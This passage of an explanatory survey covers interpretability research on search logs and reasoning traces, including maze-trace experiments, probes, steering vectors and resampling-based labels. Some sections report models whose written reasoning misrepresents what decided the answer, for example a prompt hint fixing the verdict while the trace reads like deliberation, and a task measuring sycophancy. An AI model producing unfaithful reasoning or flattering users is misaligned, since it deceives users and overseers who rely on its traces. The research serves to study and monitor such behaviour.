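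They also varied how they represented the state in the log. The fullest format showed the status of each unassigned variable, including whether its value was now forced. A second format showed the simplified clauses, and a third listed only the unassigned variables. The table gives the share of 3-SAT puzzles solved, first with the whole log as input and then with only the problem and the current state.

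| Description of the state | Attention | Whole log | Current state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of each variable | Masked | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| Status of each variable | Ordinary | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Simplified clauses | Masked | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Simplified clauses | Ordinary | 19.8% | 4.1% |
| Names of variables | Masked | 4.7% | Not possible |
| Names of variables | Ordinary | 18.2% | Not possible |

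Only the combination of the mask and the fuller description solved the puzzles reliably. Phua and colleagues attribute the masked network's poor score on whole logs to text positions beyond the range it saw in training, not to the content of the history. In the two sparser formats, ordinary attention did better than masked attention, presumably because the network could work out the state from earlier steps. So relying on history is sometimes the only way to determine the state.

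A simpler task shows why the format matters so much. A network traversing a tree must detect when it has visited all *k* children of a node. If the log only lists the visits in order, the network must find *k* separate entries, and its accuracy falls roughly as *r*^*k*, where *r* is the accuracy of one look-up. With *r* = 0.99 and *k* = 100, accuracy would be about 37%. When each step of the log listed the children visited so far, accuracy was nearly perfect.

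Removing the history is a slightly unfair test for the ordinary network, which was trained only on logs that included it. Training it on logs with earlier steps dropped at random did not help, as it then solved 3.8% of puzzles from the current state alone. A more direct test compared pairs of 3-SAT logs that reached the same state by different routes. The ordinary network's preferred action was the same for both logs in 71% of 28,420 pairs, while the masked network's always was, as its design guarantees.

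The preferred action includes which variable to try next, and more than one variable may be acceptable. Phua and colleagues therefore also scored the decision to go back separately, using 1,314 states, 113 of which contained a contradiction. The ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.94 with the history and 0.77 without it. The masked network had an AUROC of 0.90 with or without the history, but at the usual threshold it missed about half of the contradictions.

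When the history was available, the history-based verifier did slightly better than the other one. Linear probes trained to read the correct decision from the activations were also more accurate on the ordinary network (92.4%) than on the masked one (89.6%). A researcher comparing only probe accuracies might conclude that the ordinary network represented the state better. Much of the probes' accuracy was also available from the text, since a simple classifier using features of the written state got 81.6%, or 83.0% with features of the history added.

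The masked network also did better on the other tasks. On puzzles with five blocks to stack, it solved 51%, compared with 9% for the ordinary network. But all of these networks are small, and simple hand-written rules solved every 3-SAT puzzle in the main test. Phua and colleagues suggest that pretrained language models may also rely on history when they search, but leave this question to later work. The finding is more directly relevant to ChainSearch, whose model was also a small transformer trained on logs with their full history. Its reachability probe might be detecting some of that history.

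### Correct answers after invalid traces

Even a log with carefully chosen labels describes only the search that the network wrote down. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid to test how closely the written search and the answer are connected.

Their logs came from the search method A\*. Here the score of a cell, with lower being better, is

*f* = *g* + *h*

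where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. A cell three steps from the start, with the goal four columns and two rows away, has *f* = 3 + 6 = 9. The log records each cell when A\* adds it to the list of open cells and again when A\* closes it. A checker can replay a log written by a network and find illegal operations, such as exploring a wall or closing a cell that was never open. It also checks that the final path is the one the log leads to.

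The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model, trained on mazes without loops, solved 79.9% of new mazes of this kind, and 97.7% of those solutions followed a valid trace. A second model, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, solved 56.2%, and 81.1% of those solutions followed a valid trace. The second model therefore reached a correct solution after an invalid trace on about one maze in ten.

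This standard of validity is strict, because one illegal operation invalidates a trace of several thousand tokens, even if it contains most of a correct search. The connection between valid traces and correct solutions weakened on harder problems. A model trained on traces of up to 3,500 tokens solved 16.2% of the mazes that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and only about half of those solutions followed a valid trace.

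In the more surprising experiment, each training maze came with the trace of a different maze but kept its own correct path as the answer. The table shows the share of test mazes each model solved. "Caves" are mazes with open chambers and loops, and neither model saw any in training.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
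| Without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they usually did at least as well as the models trained on correct ones. When the two kinds of trace were mixed, a small share of swapped traces lowered accuracy, but as the share grew, accuracy rose again to about its original level or higher. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as a sign that traces help by being consistent, whether or not they are correct.

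Part of the benefit may come from extra computation, since a transformer runs once more for every token it writes. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should separate this effect from the content of the trace and from the hidden states. Wang cites experiments in which meaningless filler text preserved much of the gain from intermediate steps on some tasks. Swapped traces fit that pattern, though they have much more structure than filler.

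The swapped-trace result shows that a network can learn to solve mazes by a method its log doesn't describe. It doesn't show that a network trained on correct traces ignores its own. If it did, its much worse performance on the caves would be hard to explain. It may follow its trace and go wrong when the trace does, whereas the network trained on swapped traces had to learn to rely on the maze itself. Or learning to write accurate traces may take up capacity that would otherwise go into finding paths. It would help to decide between these explanations if researchers gave the network trained on correct traces another maze's trace at test time and checked whether its path changed.

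Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct paths, weakened the link between valid traces and correct solutions in one of the models. On mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct solutions that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. By the end, the model solved about half of all test mazes correctly after an invalid trace. In the model trained on mazes without loops, validity stayed at about 98%.

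Valmeekam and colleagues also compared the length of each written trace with the length of the real A\* search. For the model trained on mazes without loops, the two lengths had a rank correlation of 0.98 on new mazes of that kind (1 means the same order). On mazes with random walls the correlation was 0.02, which they interpret as evidence that trace length doesn't reflect the difficulty of the problem. But the model solved none of those mazes, so the result is weak evidence about what trace length reflects when the model can do the task.

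In a follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters and report largely consistent results, but they warn that the model's unknown earlier training complicates the comparison. They also cite a companion study with similar findings on question answering. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues against treating intermediate tokens as a record of thought, but it draws on the same maze experiments, so it is not independent confirmation.

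### Search inside the network

The search log may not describe the network's computation, but researchers can try to recover that computation from the network itself. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* for small transformers that write no log. Each transformer is given a list of one-way connections between points, with a start and a goal, and outputs the next point on a path to the goal.

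The researchers first had to make sure the network needed to search. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually a step or two away. A network trained on such graphs answered 93% of questions correctly when it had to look four steps ahead, but only 26% when it had to look five. The researchers then generated graphs that required each number of steps equally often and offered no useful shortcuts. A six-layer network trained on these was nearly perfect.

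To find out how it worked, they changed one attention weight at a time, to zero or to a large value, and noted which changes affected the answer. For each weight that mattered, they altered parts of the input to see what information it depended on. They then joined these operations into a graph from the input to the answer.

The result was an algorithm they call path-merging. Take a chain of points *a* → *b* → *c* → *d* → *e*. At first, each point's vector records which point comes next. In the next layer, *a* copies the information held by *b*, so it reaches *c*. Meanwhile, *c* copies from *d* and reaches *e*. One layer later, *a* copies from *c* and also reaches *e*. The distance covered can double with each layer, and the network does this for every point at once. A log of a depth-first search, which visits one point at a time, would describe this process poorly even if every line were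 correct.

Saparov and colleagues found path-merging in 92% to 99% of test inputs for the network trained on balanced graphs, and in at most 5% for an untrained one. But finding the algorithm doesn't guarantee that the answer comes from it. Another network, trained to look up to 12 steps ahead, got only about half of the questions right at the longest distances tested, yet the researchers still found path-merging in more than 80% of those inputs. They note that a network may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time.

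The training data can also determine whether a network learns to search. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can tell whether two points are connected in graphs up to 3^*L* steps across, which is nine steps for two layers. Training graphs within that limit push the network toward the real algorithm, while larger ones push it toward a shortcut based on how many connections each point has. In their experiments, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm when the training data excluded graphs that were too large.

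Other path-finding networks use different methods. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes one that finds shortest paths by comparing distances between the vectors it has learned for a graph's connections. The paper contrasts it with an earlier network, trained on binary trees, that advances step by step through its layers.

For a general language model, the evidence is weaker. In *We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) gave the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1 a description of a few connected rooms and asked whether a given path was valid. At each layer, they picked the two rooms with the most similar activations and treated that pair as one step of a search. They then compared the resulting sequence with every order in which breadth-first or depth-first search could have explored the rooms. On average, 18% of the steps matched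 breadth-first search and 24% matched depth-first search. The larger model did not match either search closely.

The attention results were somewhat different. In the smaller model, the final token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of 32 layers, and more to the incorrect path in only three. Eberle and colleagues suggest that the model gradually shifts toward the right path without an exhaustive search.

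The case study is evidence against a simple version of the search hypothesis, in which each layer takes one step and the most similar pair of rooms shows which step it was. A network using path-merging could fail the same test because it extends many paths at once. The researchers also tested only one small tree. They didn't intervene on the activations, so the attention pattern might accompany the model's answer without producing it.

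### Controls for a search log

The most basic control is a text-only baseline, a classifier that predicts the label from the log without access to the network. The baseline has to be limited to simple features, such as the count of remaining numbers and the last operation. An unrestricted program can always calculate from a Countdown log whether the target is reachable, so it would score perfectly and no probe could beat it. As with Garg's floor for Othello, the result depends on which features the researcher includes.

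Matched logs can rule out some cues without anyone having to list them. Suppose the numbers are again 2, 3 and 5, but the target is now 25.

| Log | Steps so far | Numbers left | Can they make 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5, 5 | Yes, 5 × 5 |
| B | 3 + 5 = 8 | 2, 8 | No, only 10, 6, 16 or 4 |
| C | 2 × 5 = 10, failure, return to start, 2 + 3 = 5 | 5, 5 | Yes, 5 × 5 |
| D | 2 × 5 = 10, failure, return to start, 3 + 5 = 8 | 2, 8 | No, only 10, 6, 16 or 4 |

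Logs A and C have the same state but different histories. A probe for reachability should give the same answer for both, while a probe that counts failures would not. Logs C and D share a history up to the last move but end in different states, so the reachability probe's answer should change. Both last moves are additions, so a probe can no longer predict the label from the plus sign.

Both kinds of pair are necessary. Phua and colleagues trained one network with an extra penalty meant to make its decisions independent of history. Its decisions became nearly independent, but only because it always favored continuing, and it missed every contradiction. Such a network would look ideal if tested only on the pair A and C, but the pair C and D would reveal its failure.

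The requirement applies only to the verdict. The history should still affect which move comes next, since it makes sense for the network to avoid trying 2 × 5 again after returning to the start in log C. A researcher also needs many pairs from many puzzles, because whether they can make 25 is not the only difference between 5 and 5 and 2 and 8. For example, a probe that detected two equal numbers would pass all four tests above.

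To test whether the network uses what the probe reads, the researcher must change the activations but not the text. The researcher could run the network on logs C and D and copy the activations at the last position from D into the run on C. The text would still show 5 and 5. If the network then went back, something in the copied activations would have caused it.

The network might go back because of the numbers 2 and 8, or simply because mixing two runs disrupts it. Copying from a log that ends with 5 and 20, which can also make 25, would help test this. If the network goes back after this swap too, the first result is not evidence that it represents dead ends. Copying only the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction would narrow the test further. If a swap has no effect, later layers may have recovered the original state from the earlier text, as happened with the edited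 disc in Othello-GPT.

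## What can be learned from reasoning traces that nobody labelled?

A researcher can write matched search logs for Countdown because the puzzle has a fixed set of moves and a solver can label every state. Ordinary reasoning has neither. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) quotes a language model that wrote, while working on a competition geometry problem, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup." We have no rule for identifying what state the reasoning had reached by then, and no program that can calculate whether it could still succeed.

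### What a natural trace lacks

Free-form text has no agreed list of states. One reader might start a new state at every sentence and another at every change of method, so they would record the same trace differently.

The text may also fail to reflect the computation that produced the answer. A trace's faithfulness is how closely it reflects that computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates faithfulness from legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer needed). Some traces are illegible. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Other traces are legible but mislead about when the model settled on its answer. In *Reasoning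 Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that even when a probe can already decode a model's answer with high confidence, the model can keep writing with no sign of that answer in the text.

A cautious researcher might therefore use natural traces only for qualitative transfer, looking for the kind of pattern an earlier study found, without scoring it against known answers. Someone who had found a dead-end signal in Countdown might check whether something similar appears when a language model writes "this isn't working". Any score would need labels, and the labels would be somebody's opinion of the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that it is hard to find questions purely about intermediate reasoning whose true answers we can establish another way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*,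 argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The maze networks that found correct paths after writing the trace of a different maze are a reason to take that claim seriously.

The trouble with this policy is that a qualitative finding can hardly fail, because reasoning models write "wait" and "let me check" so often that a researcher looking for signs of backtracking will find some.

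It is also stricter than some problems require. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave language models life-and-death problems from the board game Go, in which the player must find the move that decides whether a group of stones survives, and let the models reason in any form. Another language model then picked out the moves and verdicts in each text and arranged them as a search tree. On 300 sampled problems, its trees agreed with the judgement of two human experts 93% to 98% of the time.

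Every problem came with a verified solution, so Bai and colleagues could measure how much of the written search went into wrong first moves and how early the right one appeared. They found that models often picked a good move from a set of options but failed to propose one. On easy problems, Kimi-K2.5 got 52% right when choosing among four moves and 28% when proposing its own.

These scores measure the written search, so a model that had settled on a move before it began to write could still score well. Most reasoning that people ask for also has no verified solution tree, so the labels have to come from somewhere else.

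### A million traces and very few insights

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 pointed out passages where a model wrote something like "Wait" and then re-evaluated its approach. Many people took these "aha moments" as a sign that the model could notice and correct its own mistakes. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* by collecting more than a million traces and checking whether those that changed course were more often right.

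They trained three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning and saved copies at regular intervals. The smallest model worked on cryptic crosswords, mathematics problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles out of the way to free a car. The larger two worked only on mathematics. Each saved copy attempted every problem eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is.

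To label the traces, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro first searched each one for a list of cue phrases, such as "wait", "scratch that" and "I was wrong". A trace with no cue counted as having no shift. For the rest, the language model GPT-4o judged whether the trace also contained a material revision, such as rejecting an earlier hypothesis or switching method. Doubtful cases counted as no shift.

This procedure found shifts in about 6.3% of all traces. In the smallest model's traces, accuracy was 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without one. The results for each kind of puzzle are less clear, so this gap may be weaker evidence that shifts do harm than it looks.

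| Puzzle | Traces | Share with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 723,200 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 16.4% |

The model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, with or without a shift, but those puzzles account for 83% of the shifted traces and only 41% of the others. If shifts made no difference within each kind of puzzle, the shifted traces would still have an accuracy of only about 5%. Most of the overall gap in accuracy therefore reflects which puzzles produced the shifts. In crosswords, the shifted traces were more accurate than the others.

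In mathematics the gap is real but smaller than it looks. Models change course more on problems they find hard, so d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also compared traces on the same problem, adjusting for temperature. The gap fell from 18 percentage points to 8. (In crosswords, the advantage of shifted traces fell to 3 points, which could easily be chance.)

Even the remaining 8 points don't show that changing course hurts, because a model may write "wait" mostly when an attempt has already gone wrong. The shift could then improve its chances and still leave them below average. Similarly, people who have just seen a doctor are in worse health on average than people who haven't, even if the doctor helped them.

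The labels have weaknesses too. On 20 test items, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators 90% of the time, but pairs of humans agreed with each other only 70% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement between humans was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. The paper also gives two rates of shifts for DeepSeek-R1 on the same mathematics problems, at most 0.25% at any temperature and 4.96% overall, which can't both come from one labelling procedure.

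The shifts were also not entirely spontaneous. The crossword prompt told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, and the mathematics prompt told it to start again if it found an error. The mathematics prompt also limited the output to 750 tokens, whereas current reasoning models use thousands.

The study still gives reason not to treat a cue word as evidence of insight. The models rarely changed course, and on mathematics a change of course predicted failure. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran the model a second time with a "Wait" message added to prompt reconsideration, accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second run corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. The gains on the other puzzles were tiny. So the same kind of phrase can accompany failure when the model produces it and improvement when a researcher inserts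 it, and we can't distinguish these cases by counting phrases in finished traces.

### Steering a model to backtrack

Venhoff and colleagues, in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), made models reconsider by changing their activations instead of inserting words. They worked with the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, smaller models trained to imitate R1's reasoning, and looked for directions in the activations that correspond to behaviours such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty.

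*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) follows their method and sets out the recipe for one of these models. The researchers had the model write a set of traces and asked GPT-4o to mark the sentences in which it backtracked. The steering vector is a difference between two averages:

*v* = (mean activations around backtracking sentences) − (mean activations over all the traces)

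The subtraction removes whatever backtracking sentences share with ordinary ones, but it leaves anything that tends to accompany backtracking. That could include a judgement that the current approach has failed, a general tone of doubt, or just the word "wait".

Venhoff and colleagues then added or subtracted the vector as the models reasoned, and compared the output with the models' normal reasoning. Adding the backtracking vector made a model backtrack more, and steering could also raise or lower how much uncertainty it expressed. This is causal evidence from realistic traces, and it didn't require a solver.

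However, the labels only record how GPT-4o classified the sentences. If GPT-4o counted nearly every sentence that starts with "Wait" as backtracking, the vector might be a direction for starting sentences that way, and adding it would produce more of them. Under steering, the Countdown model declared 52 equal to 46, which shows that a direction can change a verdict without changing the arithmetic behind it. In a logged search, one could check whether the steered model backtracks from dead ends more often than from live states. A similar check on a natural trace requires a way to measure how well the reasoning was going when the model backtracked.

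### Getting labels by running the model again

Resampling provides such a measure. Researchers cut a trace short, run the model many times from that point and count the outcomes. Subhnil and colleagues used this method to label traces as recoverable or not.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues explain why repeated runs are needed in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum. Suppose a model has to pick a random number between 1 and 100, and we want to predict from its partial reasoning whether the number will be 50 or lower. We learn very little from a single run that ends in 37, because another run from the same text might end in 86. The meaningful quantity is how often the number is 50 or lower, which we can measure only with repeated runs.

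A label of this kind is ground truth about the model's behaviour under particular settings. Another researcher with the same model can regenerate it and should get nearly the same result, which isn't true of two people's opinions about whether a sentence expresses insight. It also has a known margin of error. If the true rate is *p* and there are *n* runs, the standard error of the estimate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

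At a rate of one half, that is 18 percentage points with 8 runs and 7 points with 50.

Ivanova and colleagues used labels like these to build a public set of nine tasks for comparing methods of analysing reasoning traces. Some tasks involve predicting what the model will do next, such as whether it is about to stop reasoning. Others involve detecting whether a hint in the prompt changed its answer, or whether a trace is unusually long for the question. The researchers compared three kinds of probe with a classifier based on TF-IDF (word counts weighted towards rarer words) and with GPT-5.2's judgements from reading the traces.

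The task about stopping shows how much care the labels need. Qwen3-32B, the model in this task, often reaches an answer and then checks it again and again. In one example it checked an answer 13 times without ever changing it. For each cut point, Ivanova and colleagues ran 50 continuations and applied these rules:

- The label is "yes" if the reasoning ended between 20 and 60 tokens later in at least 45 of the 50.
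- The label is "no" if it went on for more than 200 tokens in at least 45 of the 50.
- They discarded every other cut point.

The 45-of-50 rule makes the labels reliable, because a point at which the model stops soon 80% of the time would pass only about one time in twenty. But the rule also limits the task to points where the model's behaviour is almost certain, so a good score is little evidence of how well a method would do on the less certain points in between.

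Longer traces are more likely to be near their end, so a method could do well just by measuring length. Ivanova and colleagues therefore balanced the "yes" and "no" examples within each 500-token length range and for each problem. They used only cut points just before the model stated an answer, so that the "no" examples also looked close to finishing.

Finally, they tested whether the methods worked on material unlike their training data (out of distribution). They trained one set of classifiers on mathematics and logic puzzles and another on chemistry questions, ethical dilemmas, reading comprehension and general reasoning tasks. They then tested both sets on the same mathematics puzzles.

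### Probes, word counts and GPT-5.2

All of the probes trained on non-mathematical text predicted stopping with an AUROC above 0.90. GPT-5.2 scored 0.60 to 0.62 when the researchers tuned it on mathematics, and did worse than chance on their main measure when they tuned it on other material. The test has only 58 examples, so a score of 0.6 has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way and could be the result of guessing. But the gap between the probes and GPT-5.2 is too large to be due to sampling error.

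The main measure exaggerates how badly GPT-5.2 did. It multiplies the share of "yes" cases that a method gets right by the share of "no" cases it gets right, so a reader who ignored the text and flipped a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A reader who also ignored the text but answered "yes" 93% of the time would score only 0.93 × 0.07, or about 0.07. GPT-5.2 answered "yes" about that often in the out-of-distribution version. Ivanova and colleagues tried several prompts without removing this bias, and they don't claim that no language model could do the task.

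The word-count classifier also beat GPT-5.2 here, so the wording evidently contained a usable sign that the model was about to stop, which GPT-5.2 did not detect. A probe that outperforms a reader therefore hasn't necessarily found anything beyond the text. The comparison was also uneven, as Ivanova and colleagues point out, because the classifiers were trained on 46,160 examples while GPT-5.2 was given a handful or none.

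Probes or word counts did best on six of the nine tasks. GPT-5.2 was better at judging whether a trace was unusually long for its question, probably because a language model can estimate how much reasoning a question needs. On some tasks, no method worked well. For example, none could reliably predict from a trace whether the model would later report higher or lower confidence than usual.

Probes can still rely on shortcuts when the labels are objective. In the task on sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), the researchers ran each question 50 times with the user's opinion in the prompt and 50 times without it. They labelled a trace sycophantic if it agreed with the user and the opinion had raised the model's rate of agreement on that question by more than 30 points. The models also tended to be less certain on those questions. A classifier that used only this uncertainty scored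 0.83, about as well as the best methods, so a probe might be detecting uncertainty rather than sycophancy.

The label also describes the question more than the individual trace. If a model's answer matches an opinion in 10% of runs when the prompt omits the opinion and in 50% when the prompt includes it, about one in five of the matching traces would probably have matched anyway. The researchers adjusted their scores for this, but no number of runs can show which traces those were.

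### How much did one step matter?

Resampling can also measure the influence of a single step. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model tends to start with the wrong approach, reasoning that each of the five base-16 digits takes four binary digits, which suggests 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits.

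Suppose the trace contains the sentence "But the leading 6 needs only three bits." We run the model 50 times from the point just before this sentence and 50 times from the point just after it. The counts in this table are invented.

| Where the continuations start | Continuations | Ending in 19 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sentence | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| After the sentence | 50 | 45 | 90% |
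| Before the sentence, leaving out those that began by making the same point | 35 | 6 | 17% |

Du and colleagues measure importance by what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage, the change in the probability of a given final answer when the step is added:

*A* = P(answer | text including the step) − P(answer | text before the step)

In this example, *A* = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/50 + 0.9 × 0.1/50) = 0.08. The sentence therefore raised the chance of answering 19 by 50 percentage points, plus or minus about 16 (two standard errors).

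The third row is closer to the measure that Bogdan and colleagues prefer. A continuation that starts just before the sentence may make the same point anyway, in which case it doesn't show what happens without that point. Bogdan and colleagues therefore leave out continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning, measuring similarity with another model that turns sentences into vectors. In the invented example, this removes 15 continuations, 14 of which had ended in 19, and the difference the sentence makes grows from 50 points to 73.

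They also compare the whole distribution of answers and not just one answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*(*a*) ln(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*))

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of continuations ending in answer *a* without the sentence, and *q*(*a*) is the share with it. *D* is 0 if the sentence does not change these shares. If all the other continuations in the example end in 20, *D* is 0.75 before filtering and 1.47 after.

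Du and colleagues object that this measure has no direction. A sentence that made the model switch from one wrong answer to another would get a high score even though the chance of the right answer stayed the same. The filtering also becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same next sentence. If 48 of the 50 continuations made the same point, only two would remain for the comparison.

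Du and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage has the opposite limitation. A step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero, because a capable model would have taken it, or an equivalent one, on every run. Removing one sentence may also understate an idea's influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models often bring back an idea later in the trace after researchers remove it, and proposes measuring what happens when the idea is absent throughout.

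The choice of measure affects which steps seem to matter. Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 traces on 10 mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. When they interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, calculations changed the answer most. When they let it continue 100 times from each point and filtered the results, sentences about plans and doubts had more influence. They suggest this is because a plan may already determine the calculations that follow it. A language model sorted the sentences into these categories, so this result, unlike the importance scores, depends partly on how that model read the text.

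### Can a reader find the steps that mattered?

Du and colleagues give two sentences from the same geometry trace that both look like routine self-checks. One suggests an error in the problem setup, and the other suggests an error in the coordinates of point A. The first didn't change the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

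To find out how common this is, they ran 50 continuations from every step of thousands of traces by small Qwen3 models. They called a step consequential if it almost certainly changed the chance of reaching the original final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In the traces they used to test readers, about one step in fifty was consequential.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to find those steps by reading the text. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if the steps a model ranks first are mostly the right ones. Guessing scores about 0.02. Even a perfect reader would score below 1, because the labels are estimates. To work out the best achievable score, they used half of each step's continuations to predict labels from the other half. The best score from a model given only instructions was about a ninth of this maximum on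 familiar datasets.

Training helped unevenly. The trained readers reached about 0.3, half of the ceiling, on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but at most 0.1 on traces that ended in a right answer, where the ceiling was between 0.51 and 0.64. Part of the success on wrong answers may be because the consequential step there is often the one that states the final answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested people on a related skill, identifying which steps in a reasoning text causally influence later ones. As the title indicates, people can form a wrong account of the reasoning.

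Du and colleagues conclude that the text only partly reveals a step's importance. It may be more accurate to say that these readers could only partly recover it. The model that wrote the trace produces its next words from the text alone, so the text and the model together determine the importance of every step, which researchers find by resampling. They seem to lack a way to predict the result without running the model.

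Their findings also help to explain the results on insight. In correct answers from the smallest Qwen3 model, steps that expressed uncertainty were among the most likely to be consequential. This seems to contradict the finding that changes of course go with lower accuracy, but that finding came from comparing traces that contain a change of course with traces that don't, while the result on uncertainty came from comparing the same trace before and after a step. Both can be true if models express doubt mainly when their reasoning is going badly. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the studies also used different models and definitions.

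Resampling can show that a whole trace made little difference to the answer. Du and colleagues asked a small Qwen3 model to judge 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a hint about the answer in the prompt. The share of traces containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In most cases the hint had apparently determined the answer before the reasoning began, even when the trace read like a careful comparison of the arguments.

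### From influence to representation

These results make it hard to justify using natural traces only for qualitative analysis. By resampling, researchers can measure how likely a model is to stop, recover or change its answer, and how much a given step contributes, and others can check the numbers. It still makes sense to keep claims about what the network represents qualitative, because resampling uses only the model's input and output text.

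Two networks that continued every partial trace in the same way would receive the same labels and importance scores, even if they worked differently inside. In a small-scale example, the networks that learned modular addition gave the same answers, although researchers found different patterns inside them.

In the example of the base-16 number, the sentence about the leading digit raised the chance of the right answer from 40% to 90%. The network may now represent the length of the leading digit, represent that 20 is wrong, or be more likely to check its work. A researcher could rule out some of these explanations by changing the text, such as by replacing the sentence with "But 20 may be wrong" and resampling. To choose among the rest, the researcher would have to change the activations while keeping the text the same.

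Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. The effects agreed weakly with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. The team considers this correlation substantial, given that resampling is noisy and also counts indirect effects. Blocking attention can show that later computation draws on a sentence, but not which information it uses.

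## Do results carry over from one stage to the next?

A researcher who finds a signal for dead ends in a small Countdown model usually hopes to learn something about large language models working on ordinary problems. The two settings differ in almost every respect, including the size of the network, its training data, the task and the source of the labels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists generalisability among the field's open problems.

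A method, a finding or a mechanism can carry over from one stage to the next. A method carries over if it still measures the same thing in the new setting. A probe that detects dead ends in Countdown logs would fail this test if, when retrained on natural traces, it responded only to the phrase "this isn't working". A finding carries over if the same statement is true of the new network, such as "its activations differ between live states and dead ends". A mechanism carries over if the new network also computes the signal in the same way. One can carry over without the others. In the work on modular addition, the same methods succeeded on several networks that arranged numbers in circles, but researchers still disagreed about whether those networks shared an algorithm.

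Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify extending a claim about one model's mechanism to another model. He lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

- They perform the same function.
- They appear at a similar point in training.
- They occupy a similar position, such as the middle layers.
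- They interact with other components in a similar way.
- They correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

He treats function as the minimum and the rest as further evidence that two mechanisms are alike.

Trott tested this on a very simple component, an attention head that attends mainly to the preceding token. He scored each head by its average attention to that token. For example, if the last three tokens of a four-token sentence give their predecessors 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 of their attention, the head scores 0.8. He measured these scores during training in language models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine runs per size, each starting from different random weights.

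In all four model sizes, such heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the run. A claim about when these heads appear would therefore hold for a new run, but a claim about their layer might not, even with the same training recipe.

This was meant to be an easy case, since all the models had similar architectures and the same training data. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the predictions. His question concerns different models, whereas moving from Countdown to natural reasoning changes the task as well, so if a result disappears, it is hard to tell which change was responsible. Research on representations that form while a model reads its prompt has partly avoided this difficulty, because several groups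 have started from the same toy task and changed the model, the prompt or the problem.

### A map learned from a list of words

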